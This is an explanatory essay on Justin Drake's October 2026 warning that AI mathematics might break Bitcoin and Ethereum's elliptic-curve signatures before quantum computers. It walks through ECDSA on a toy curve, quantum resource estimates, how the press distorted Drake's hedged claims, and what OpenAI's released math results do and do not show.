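# Justin Drake's argument that AI may break elliptic-curve cryptography within months

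## What does an elliptic-curve signature protect, and what would break it?

Bitcoin and Ethereum users authorise payments with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). Its security depends on a mathematical problem that nobody has publicly solved at full size. Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to solve it one day. On 7 October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that mathematics done by AI might solve it first, "in the worst case in months not years". *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) reports his warning alongside replies from cryptographers who see no evidence for it, and notes that nobody has shown a working attack.

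### Keys and signatures

A blockchain is a ledger of payments that many computers copy and check, with no bank in charge. Each owner of coins holds a private key, a very large secret number, and computes from it a public key that anyone may see. To pay someone, the owner writes a transaction and uses the private key to compute a signature, a pair of numbers valid only for that transaction. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

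A valid signature proves that whoever made it knew the private key, and that nobody has altered the transaction since. It doesn't show who that person is, and the computers that check payments have no names or passwords to go by, so a thief who has the key can spend the coins as the owner could. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that to own bitcoin "means to know the private key". They add that blockchains, unlike banks, tend to offer no recourse, so one forged signature is enough for a theft that nobody can reverse.

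Elliptic-curve signatures therefore work only if it is easy to compute the public key from the private key but infeasible for anyone else to recover the private key from the public key.

### A curve with nineteen points

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Cryptographers use only whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a prime number. For example, the point G = (5, 1) lies on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with the prime 17, because 5³ + 2·5 + 2 = 137, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1.

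The sum of two points on such a curve has x-coordinate x₃ = m² − x₁ − x₂ and y-coordinate m(x₁ − x₃) − y₁, where m is the slope of the line through them. When a point is added to itself, m is the slope of the tangent, (3x² + a)/(2y). For G that is 77/2. Modulo 17, 77 reduces to 9, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18 reduces to 1. The slope is therefore 9 × 9 = 81, which reduces to 13. The new x-coordinate is 169 − 10 = 159, which reduces to 6. The new y-coordinate is 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14, which reduces to 3. So 2G = (6, 3).

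Adding G repeatedly gives (10, 6), (3, 1), (9, 16), (16, 13) and then 7G = (0, 6). The points follow no visible order. The nineteenth multiple is a "point at infinity" that acts as zero, after which the cycle restarts, so G generates 19 points.

Suppose the private key is 7, so the public key is 7G = (0, 6). The owner can compute this in four steps, by doubling G to get 2G, doubling again to get 4G, and then using two additions to combine 4G, 2G and G. An outsider sees G and (0, 6) and has to work out how many copies of G add up to the second point, which is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. It is easy on a curve this small, because anyone can write out the list above and find (0, 6) in seventh place.

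The owner can sign a transaction using the same numbers. ECDSA signs a short fingerprint of the transaction; suppose it is 6. The owner picks a fresh secret number, say 4, computes 4G = (3, 1), and keeps the x-coordinate, 3, as the first half of the signature. The second half is (6 + 3 × 7)/4, computed modulo 19 because there are 19 points. The numerator, 27, reduces to 8, and 8/4 is 2. The signature is the pair 3 and 2.

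A checker, who knows neither the private key 7 nor the fresh number 4, divides the fingerprint and the signature's first half by the signature's second half, getting 6/2 = 3 and 3/2 = 11 (modulo 19, since 2 × 11 = 22 leaves 3). The checker then adds 3 copies of G to 11 copies of the public key and gets (3, 1), whose x-coordinate matches the first half of the signature. This match confirms that the signer used the private key, without revealing the key. In general, with private key d, fingerprint z, fresh number k and first half r, the second half is s = (z + rd)/k, and the checker's sum is ((z + rd)/s)G, which equals kG.

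### The same problem at full size

Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets use a curve named secp256k1. Its equation, y² = x³ + 7, is if anything simpler than the toy curve's, but its prime is much larger, at 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of points as about 2²⁵⁶. That number has 78 digits, so nobody could list all the points, but an owner can still get from private to public key in a few hundred doublings and additions.

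An attacker can do better than listing every possible key, but not by nearly enough to make the attack practical. Suppose the attacker computes many points, each a known mixture of G and the public key. If two different mixtures produce the same point, the attacker can work out the private key. Guang and colleagues show that each pair of points can coincide for at most one value of the key, and N points contain roughly N²/2 pairs. Covering 2²⁵⁶ possible keys therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ points, the square root of the number of keys. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper about a public contest to improve quantum circuits, the best known methods for ordinary computers match this, needing about 2¹²⁸ point operations on secp256k1, and no better classical way to find the private key is known when the signature scheme is properly implemented.

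Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires in bits of security. A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic steps. The curve secp256k1 works with 256-bit numbers but offers 128 bits of security. A billion machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would need about 11 billion years for 2¹²⁸ steps. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps, so an improvement that removed ten bits would make an attack about a thousand times faster but still infeasible.

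The counting argument is a theorem, but it covers only methods that add and compare points and use nothing else about the curve. No one has proved a comparable limit for methods that do use something else. Papers in the field typically word their claims carefully. *ECPack.wl* (2026), a paper on software for elliptic curves, states that for suitably chosen curves "no efficient general method is known", and Babbush and colleagues write of "the assumption" that the problem is hard.

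People believe such a hardness assumption because attempts to break it have failed. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, and four decades of work without finding a general shortcut are good evidence that the problem is hard. But that evidence covers only the methods people have tried, and having AI work on the problem changes how much weight it deserves. In a July 2026 passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that if AI becomes good at attacking cryptography, the best outcome is that "we gain real confidence in the problems we've identified". He also acknowledged that AI could undermine all of them.

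The figure of 2¹²⁸ also describes only the best published attack, and a better unpublished one could exist. On 2 December 2026 three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that it was unclear which research they meant. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

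### Breaks, bugs and thefts

A mathematical break of ECDSA would be a feasible way to compute private keys from public ones. It would work even against owners who guard their keys carefully, and no change to wallet software would fix it short of replacing the signature scheme. Reports of "hacked" wallets rarely involve a break of this kind.

Someone who tricks an owner into revealing a private key, or copies it from an infected laptop, gets only that key. A software bug can do wider damage, but programmers can fix it. For example, the toy signature needs a fresh secret number each time. If a faulty program uses the same one for two transactions, anybody can recover the private key with school algebra, even though the discrete logarithm problem is as hard as ever. In *AI meets Cryptography*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe AI-assisted audits that found faults in cryptographic software.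 They confirmed seven in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare, including a critical loss of numerical precision, and all seven now have fixes. Such results are evidence about how well people write cryptographic software, but at most weak evidence about whether the underlying mathematics will hold.

### Hashes, addresses and mining

A Bitcoin payment uses a hash function as well as ECDSA. The hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is the fingerprint that the owner signs. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to the input. Bitcoin's main hash function, SHA-256, produces 256-bit outputs.

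Hashes give many owners a second layer of protection. For the most common kinds of Bitcoin address, the ledger records only a hash of the public key. The owner reveals the key when spending, so that other computers can check that it matches the hash and use it to verify the signature. Before the first payment from an address, even someone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem would have no public key to work from. Afterwards, the key is on the ledger permanently, and any coins left at that address or sent there later lack this extra protection. Ethereum also derives its addresses by hashing the public key, using a function called Keccak-256.

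Some Bitcoin address formats don't hide the public key. The oldest format put it directly on the ledger, and so does Taproot, a format adopted in 2021, which Babbush and colleagues call a "security regression" for that reason. Coins in either format have an exposed key from the day they arrive, even if the owner has never spent anything. A payment from an address that does hide the key also reveals it shortly before the payment is final. Bitcoin adds a new block of transactions about every ten minutes on average and Ethereum about every twelve seconds, and in that interval a fast enough attacker could compute the private key and send a rival payment.

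Bitcoin also uses SHA-256 for mining, which press accounts often get wrong. Miners, the operators who assemble new blocks, compete to guess a number that makes their block's hash fall below a set threshold. This involves no private keys, so a person who broke ECDSA could take other people's coins but could not mine any faster. A shortcut in SHA-256 mining would give whoever found it an advantage over other miners but, as Stone points out, no access to anyone's coins. Ethereum gave up mining in 2022, and its blocks now depend on signatures from participants called validators, who use a different elliptic-curve scheme.

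The same confusion appears in discussions of quantum computers, and Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, call it "the single most common error in this debate". Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently and so threatens signatures. Grover's algorithm speeds up blind guessing, but only by a square root, and the overheads of quantum hardware more than cancel that gain. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that a quantum miner would manage about a tenth of the output of one ordinary mining machine, even on very generous assumptions about its speed.

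### Q-Day and the March 2026 estimate

Q-Day is the day on which a quantum computer can recover private keys from public keys in use. No such machine exists. The best-known recent estimate of what it would take comes from a paper by Babbush and colleagues, which first appeared at the end of March 2026. Most of them work at Google Quantum AI, and the co-authors include Drake and the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. The team found that Shor's algorithm could break a secp256k1 key with either at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On hardware of the type Google builds, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and run in minutes.

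A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and can be in a blend of 0 and 1 until someone measures it. Physical qubits are the actual devices, and they are noisy. The estimate assumes an error about once in every thousand operations. To compute reliably, engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, so that errors can be caught and corrected. The estimate works out at roughly 400 physical qubits for each logical one. A Toffoli gate is an elementary operation on three qubits that flips the third if the other two are both 1. These gates take up most of the resources needed to run Shor's algorithm on an error-corrected machine, so their number measures how long the computer must run, while the number of logical qubits measures how big it must be.

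Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for the control system to react at each Toffoli gate and another 5 for overhead. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. Half of the calculation does not depend on the target's public key, so an attacker could do it in advance and then need only 9 to 12 minutes, close to Bitcoin's average interval between blocks. Ninety million is between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷, whereas an ordinary computer would need about 2¹²⁸ steps. A quantum step is far slower and takes far more resources than a classical one, but the problem that looks out of reach for ordinary computers is quite a modest calculation for a quantum computer.

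Unusually, the team kept its circuits secret and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof's software had a bug that undermined its guarantee, which Babbush and colleagues fixed in a revised version in April. Better reassurance came about two months after the first release, when the French researcher André Schrottenloher independently found the main hidden improvement and published it in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), as EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports.

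The requirement has been falling for years without any change in the hardware. Gershteyn and Alber trace it from a 2017 estimate of about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. By November 2026, Guang and colleagues were using as their baseline a design with 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates, little more than half the gates of the comparable March version. Other groups have tried to reduce the number of physical qubits. EtherWorld cites a figure of about 10,000 from the start-up Oratomic for neutral-atom computers. *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?* (Thompson, 2026) reports a theoretical design that would need about 30,000 specialised qubits and roughly an hour per key. These totals assume different kinds of hardware from Google's, so they do not show that the March figure has fallen by as much.

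Today's quantum computers fall far short of the March design on every count, though by very different margins. Gershteyn and Alber put the largest at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits in June 2026; the March design needs about 400 times as many. The gap in logical qubits looks much narrower, since the best demonstrations had reached almost a hundred. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, describes a calculation this autumn that used 70 error-corrected logical qubits. But a machine must also keep its logical qubits running long enough to finish the attack. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) summarised a trial by the hardware company Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase in which 12 logical qubits went through 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. The March design calls for tens of millions of Toffoli gates, each of which takes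 many physical operations.

Error rates may be the hardest part. Guang and colleagues multiply the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates to count the opportunities for error. Their baseline has about 57 billion, so the chance of an error at each one must stay well below one in 57 billion. In October Quantinuum announced a record of about five logical errors per million on its Helios machine, ten times better than its previous best, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Quantinuum multiplica por 10 su récord de corrección de errores cuánticos*. The two rates may not use quite the same unit, but they differ by a factor of roughly 100,000. Quantinuum expects fault-tolerant computing, meaning machines that correct their errors faster than they make them, in 2029.

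Forecasts of when this will happen differ. In June Drake put the chance of Q-Day at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032. Gershteyn and Alber put it at about one in six by 2035 and 60% by 2050. They average expert surveys, which centre on the late 2030s, with a hardware model, which centres on the early 2050s. They weight the two equally because they have no reason to prefer either, so their near-term figures are uncertain. Babbush and colleagues offer no date. They doubt that qubit counts are a good guide, because progress comes in jumps as engineers remove particular obstacles. They also warn against waiting for a public demonstration on a small curve, because a 256-bit key may be broken soon after a 32-bit one.

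None of these forecasts covers a classical attack, which would run on ordinary computers. It would need a new mathematical idea but no new type of machine. Drake raised this possibility in October.

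## What did Drake say, and how did he qualify it?

Drake is a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. Wise (2026) points out in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* that he had helped to write the March estimate and had spent months warning about quantum computers before he turned to AI.

Drake gave his earlier views in an interview with Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman of the podcast Bankless, transcribed as *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025). The transcript is dated July 2025, but Hoffman refers to January 2025 as a year ago, so the interview probably took place in early 2026. Drake said he wanted Ethereum to be fully secure against quantum computers by 2029, and that he had come to see the upgrade as a chance for Ethereum "to stand out" against Bitcoin and conventional finance.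 He therefore has a professional stake in the upgrade he recommends.

### The post of 7 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results that its AI had produced. Drake responded the next day with a post on X that drew millions of views. The fullest press account is *비트코인·이더리움 서명, 양자컴퓨터보다 AI가 먼저 뚫을 수도…드레이크 '벙커 모드' 촉구*, by the Korean reporter Chae Dong-su, 채 (2026). *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, by Torpey (2026), gives the central sentence in English. Drake wrote that in his opinion it was "now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", and that this could happen "in the worst case in months not years".

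Drake makes two claims in this sentence. The first is that a classical attack might arrive before a quantum computer does. He had put even odds on Q-Day by 2032, so a classical break in 2029 could well prove him right on this claim. The second is about how soon a break could come, and it covers only the worst case. He gave no best guess of when a break would come, and none of the press accounts quotes a probability. He could have written the same sentence whether he put the chance of a break within a year at 2% or 40%.

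Drake did not announce an attack or say that anyone had broken ECDSA. According to 채, he told readers not to hurry, because a hasty migration would do more harm than good. He asked the industry to "calmly begin planning" a controlled move of funds to fresh addresses, starting with the largest holders. The same article cites the trade publication CryptoSlate, which noted that OpenAI had not reported an attack on blockchain cryptography either.

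Later accounts left out much of this. Wise wrote that Drake had predicted that AI "will 'break' elliptic curve cryptography within 'months'", and that he considered the breakthrough "essentially inevitable". The words "break" and "months" come from Drake's post, but Wise added "will", which turns Drake's worst case into his forecast. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *Crypto Gurus Concerned AI Is Poised to Crack Blockchain Math*, also suggests that a break is imminent. Torpey's "could" is closer to what Drake wrote.

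People in the industry disagreed about Drake's tone. Coinbase's head of cryptography called the idea "the very definition of FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. Meltem Demirors, a partner at the investment firm Crucible, thanked Drake for a measured notice. The custody company BitGo replied that it had offered "bunker mode" since 2013. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, responded the same day, saying he didn't want anyone to "scramble to move their funds", but that people should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously. Some coverage contrasted Buterin's caution with Drake's alarm, although Drake had also told people not to rush.

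Accounts of the post also differ on what Drake said about superintelligence. Tangermann quotes him as writing that OpenAI's release "made it clear that mathematical superintelligence is upon us". In Chae's Korean version it has "arrived". The phrase "already here" also circulates, but it is not in any passage quoted by Torpey, Tangermann or Wise, and is probably a paraphrase or a translation back into English. The closest match dates from two months later and is in 新浪网's *AI 数学突破引爆加密危机* (2026), a Chinese summary, on the portal Sina, of Drake's December interview with Bankless. Drake reportedly said there that entities able to analyse problems orders of magnitude faster than people "have already appeared". The summary credits a service called Woofun AI and is not a transcript, so the wording may not be his.

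"Upon us" can mean that something has come or is about to. Drake's next lines, as Tangermann quotes them, are about the near future: "We are about to live through weeks where centuries of mathematical progress happen."

### What he meant by a break

Cryptographers often call a scheme broken once someone finds an attack that beats the security its designers promised, even if the attack would take too much computation to run. A way to recover a secp256k1 key in 2¹¹⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would be major news in the field, but a billion fast machines would still need about 41,000 years per key.

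Drake's definition, which Torpey quotes, is much more demanding. It requires "fast private key recovery", for example in one week, on existing hardware such as a large cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The 2¹¹⁰ attack would not meet it.

He later gave specific figures. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* reported his view that a curve with 100 bits of security would still be beyond any state, that 80 bits might be within a state's reach, and that a large GPU cluster could carry out the attack at about 60 bits. To complete 2⁶⁰ steps in a week, a cluster would need to perform about two trillion steps a second. Going from 128 bits to 60 means cutting the work by a factor of 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion.

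Torpey notes that the warning concerns ECDSA specifically, and that Bitcoin's newer Taproot format uses a different scheme, Schnorr signatures. But Schnorr signatures in Bitcoin use the same curve and the same kind of key pair, so anyone who could compute private keys from public ones could forge them too.

The one-week figure also helps to explain Drake's advice in October to use fresh addresses. An attacker who needs a week per key can't intercept a payment in the minutes before it becomes final, and can only go after keys that have been public for longer. A fresh address is a good defence against an attack that slow. Drake had given the same advice in early 2026, when he told Adams and Hoffman that "don't reuse your addresses" was the easy mitigation against the first quantum computers, which he also expected to be slow.

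### The argument in five steps

Drake made his case in pieces, partly in the post and partly in later remarks. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI now does mathematics better than people do.
2. Cryptographers believe their hardness assumptions because people have tried to refute them and failed. If AI is a much better mathematician than those people, their failure is weaker evidence than it seemed.
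3. Elliptic curves have a rich algebraic structure that a good enough mathematician might exploit.
4. A break could therefore come suddenly, from a single new idea.
5. Preparation is slow, so it should begin now, before anyone knows whether a break is coming.

He relied on OpenAI's release for the first step and pointed to recently overturned beliefs for the second. According to 채, he named the conjecture that no method of multiplying whole numbers can beat a certain speed, and the 3SUM conjecture, which sets a similar limit on finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. These examples fit his argument because a hardness assumption is also a belief that no fast method exists. He also mentioned Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He considered its unexpected refutation in May a warning shot.

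In December he reportedly made the point using the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. In the words of the 新浪网 summary, AI is resetting to zero the trust that cryptography has built up over decades. Taken literally, that goes too far, because the failed attacks are still evidence against an easy shortcut, though weaker evidence against one that people would find very hard to discover.

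When discussing the structure of elliptic curves, Drake mentioned Schoof's algorithm, the Frobenius map and pairings, which mathematicians use to study these curves. He contrasted curves with hash functions, whose designers try to leave as little algebraic structure as possible. He also asked whether "magical" 64-byte ECDSA signatures were too good to be true. Signatures built from hash functions alone usually take up thousands of bytes. The algebra of elliptic curves makes the shorter signatures possible, and Drake suspects that it may also help an attacker. His suspicion is a reason to look for a weakness, but it isn't evidence that one exists. In his December ranking of the main algebraic targets, Drake rated elliptic curves as harder to break than RSA and finite-field systems.

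His fourth step also depends on the contrast with hash functions. He reportedly said in December that hash functions tend to weaken gradually, as attackers get through a few more of their internal rounds, while an algebraic system can collapse at once. But in the same interview he allowed for a slower decline in elliptic curves too, from 128 bits of security to 100, and then to 80 or 60. A slower decline might give the public some warning, and only a sudden collapse would leave people no time to respond.

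The structure of curves doesn't establish that a break is possible, and AI can find only an attack that exists. The chance of a break by some date is the chance that a practical attack exists, multiplied by the chance that someone finds it in time if it does. Drake's claim about mathematical superintelligence is mostly relevant to whether someone would find an attack. The fallen conjectures and the structure of curves are only indirect evidence about whether one exists. A person who was certain that AI would find any practical attack within a year, but gave only a 5% chance that one exists, should put the chance of a break within the year at 5%.

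Drake seems to accept this. According to 新浪网, he said in December that if a classical attack on secp256k1 exists, a superintelligent AI will very probably find it. He does not expect AI to make every hard problem easy, though. He was reportedly 99% sure that P does not equal NP, which means that for some problems it is easy to check an answer but no efficient method can find one. Even if he is right, ECDSA could still be broken. Nobody has shown that the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is among the hardest problems with easily checked answers, so it could turn out to be easy even if others are hard.

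The fifth step requires only a small chance of a break. If an owner could protect a whole holding at a cost of 0.1% of its value, the precaution would pay off on average whenever the chance of losing everything exceeded one in a thousand. Drake had reasoned this way about quantum computers too. In early 2026 he named 2032 as his date for Q-Day, said the machines might well arrive later, and added that "we need to be prepared for the worst case scenario". So a cryptographer who replies that there is no evidence of an attack has not contradicted him. They disagree about how likely an undiscovered attack is and how much an unquantified risk should count against the cost and danger of moving funds.

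### How his forecasts changed

Drake has given numerical estimates of the quantum threat since early 2026, and they have become steadily more pessimistic. In the interview with Adams and Hoffman, his "personal Q-Day" was 2032. By this he meant at least a 1% chance, and more likely than not a double-digit percentage. The date was a deadline for being ready, and he said experts' dates ranged from 2031 to 2038.

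In June, Drake put the chance of a quantum break at 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032. According to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*, he gave these odds after Schrottenloher rediscovered Google's hidden improvement and Oratomic made its claim about 10,000 qubits. Drake called Oratomic's figure "mind-bogglingly low" but, after a couple of hundred hours of research, concluded that the technology was real. In the December interview, he reportedly gave a 10% chance by 2029, a year earlier than his June date for the same odds.

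His forecast for AI has no numbers of this kind. The October post gave months as the worst case. On 2 December EconoTimes reported that he thought AI could expose weaknesses "within months", and referred to its own earlier coverage of a "2027-2028 risk window". That window opens less than three months after the October post and closes almost 27 months after it, so it includes years as well as months.

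In October, Drake asked people to prepare for the possibility that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography before quantum computers did. By December, if the 新浪网 summary is accurate, he considered AI the more urgent threat. He had also extended the warning to other kinds of algebraic cryptography, including lattices, the basis of the main post-quantum standards.

Drake's timing became no more specific. He said "within months" in both October and December, which moved the implied deadline two months later. If he keeps repeating it, the deadline will keep moving and he can never be shown wrong. The end of 2028 is the closest he has come to a checkable date, and even if nothing has happened by then, the risk may still have been real.

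The outcome described in the December version was also milder, since exposing a weakness is much less serious than recovering a key in a week. Drake said the curves would still be safe if their security fell to 100 bits. He reportedly thought Bitcoin and Ethereum would have time to migrate, provided the AI companies were open about what they found.

### What he later said lay behind the post

In the December interview, Drake said he based the post on public results, private knowledge and intuition. This account comes only from the 新浪网 summary.

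The public part was that none of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release concerned cryptography. Some weeks later Drake learned that OpenAI does not let ordinary employees ask its unreleased frontier models about cryptography. He can't have had this rule in mind on 7 October, because he didn't yet know of it. The rule can also be read in two opposite ways. OpenAI may restrict such questions because it fears what the answers would be, or because it has already seen some. But if few people may ask, one would expect no cryptography papers even if the models had found nothing.

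Drake had some reason to suspect that companies hold results back. He described the secrecy over Google's quantum circuits as a new kind of academic censorship, and Craig Gidney of Google later admitted that he had known the main trick for a year and kept quiet under pressure. But Google had at least told the public that an improvement existed, while OpenAI had announced nothing comparable about elliptic curves.

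When he wrote the post, Drake knew privately of a research programme on the security of lattice cryptography that had been in preparation for months. Two cryptographers were coordinating AI companies, academics and governments, and hoped to persuade the companies to treat stronger cryptography as a public good. The programme led to the lattice results that Anthropic announced around the end of November, including an attack that is not yet practical and would need a quantum computer. Drake therefore had reason to expect that AI would soon produce serious work on cryptography. But lattices and elliptic curves are different mathematical objects, and nothing in the summary suggests that he knew of an attack on elliptic curves.

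Drake had long wanted to retire elliptic curves, and Buterin had publicly doubted lattices for years. Drake is also pessimistic about AI in general. He reportedly told Bankless that superintelligence could bring a utopia, keep people as pets or drive them extinct, and that cryptography was a small warm-up for that larger problem. Someone with these views would be quick to see a threat in OpenAI's results. Drake has also worked closely on the systems at risk, so his hunch deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

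## What had AI done in mathematics when he gave the warning, and since?

Drake's argument starts from the claim that AI now does mathematics better than people, which he based on results OpenAI had published the day before his post. According to OpenAI's announcement of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results came from an unreleased internal model. The average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related findings, from about 4,000 problems tried. Most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

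On 21 September, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had begun training on 28 August and had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Fifteen days later, less than six weeks after training began, OpenAI published 372 groups.

### What the numbers imply

The 372 results are about 9% of the 4,000 problems the model tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

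The success rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get the ten solutions it published in the summer, which would be 2%.

The three-hour average covers only successes. If each failure used as much computing as a success, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000, so each published result would have cost between $1,000 and $11,000 with failures included. That is still very cheap for a problem that specialists may have spent years on.

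Drake used a more flattering figure, saying in December that the release had solved 18% of the 500 leading unsolved problems in mathematics, according to 新浪网. He was probably relying on a "top 500" list from a site called Proof Atlas. Leech and colleagues count 90 of those problems, or 18%, among the ones OpenAI's model apparently solved. But AI systems ranked the list, so it doesn't show which problems mathematicians themselves think matter most. Oddly, the model also did twice as well on the leading problems as on the full set. OpenAI may have put extra effort into the famous ones, as it did for at least one result described below.

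Computers have checked many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a program verifies every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, counts 300 main results in Lean out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 out of 722. The lower figure may be an earlier count, because OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them. The number of manuscripts fell from 722 to 719 when OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error. It also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

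### Three of the October results

Some results prove a statement, some refute a common belief, and some give a faster way to compute something. Only a faster method resembles breaking a cipher, because a thief needs a procedure that computes a private key from the public one.

The most celebrated result in the release is about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. The inputs at which the function equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Each input is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a plane, and all the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip between horizontal coordinates 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, and these regions get narrower further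 up.

In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a horizontal coordinate above 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none lies below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the prediction can be wrong by at most about 10³⁵, or one part in a thousand. If all the zeros lie on the centre line, the maximum error would be around 10²⁰.

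This proof confirms what mathematicians already believed. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". The proof does show that some algorithms, including a well-known test for whether a number is prime, can work without random choices, but the versions with random choices were already fast.

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns a puzzle in which the solver must give each of many points a colour from a fixed palette. Each link between two points has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, the solver can find it easily by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if a rule fails. The puzzle becomes much harder when a few rules have to fail. Khot conjectured that, with a large enough palette, it is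 NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which no more than 1% can. NP-hard means that an efficient method would also solve a huge family of other problems that most experts think have no efficient solution.

The model proved the conjecture by finding an efficient way to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard logic problem in that family, into a puzzle of this type. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists some consequences, which the model also proved directly. One concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Guaranteeing any higher percentage is now known to be NP-hard.

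A proof of this kind rules out shortcuts unless all the problems in that family are easy, so it is nearly the opposite of an attack. A similar proof about elliptic curves would be very good news for Bitcoin holders.

The model proved that L = BPL, which means that a computer with very little memory can solve without coin tosses every problem that it can solve with them. L stands for the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a billion bits, that is a small multiple of 30 bits, enough to keep track of a few positions in the data but not to copy much of it. BPL stands for the problems that such a computer can solve if it may also toss coins and occasionally give a wrong answer. Random choices can sometimes take the place of memory. For example, a person who remembers almost nothing can test whether two rooms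 in a maze are connected by wandering at random for long enough.

Like the Unique Games proof, this result settles a question about what computers can do in principle. It replaces randomised methods with deterministic ones without making them faster, and no cipher relied on the result being false.

### Faster algorithms in the release

The release seems more relevant to code-breaking than these three results alone suggest. Its catalogue lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and judging by their titles, at least a dozen are new or faster algorithms. They include the faster multiplication of whole numbers that Drake cited, a method for factorising polynomials without random choices, and an efficient way to schedule jobs on three identical machines.

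Subset Sum is a helpful case because its step counts resemble those for breaking elliptic curves. The problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Since 1974 the best general method had taken about 2^(n/2) steps, the square root of the number of possible selections. OpenAI's model found one that takes about 2^(0.49n). For 256 numbers, that reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁵, which is perhaps six times fewer but still far too many to carry out.

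The scheduling result is a bigger change, because it provides an efficient method where researchers had not known whether one existed. It supports Drake's point about hardness assumptions better than the zeta function result does, because it shows that a shortcut existed even though people had searched for decades without finding one. However, nobody had chosen these problems for their difficulty or used them to protect money. Cryptographers chose elliptic curves because attacks on them kept failing, so the solution of another long-open problem is only modest evidence that elliptic curves will be broken.

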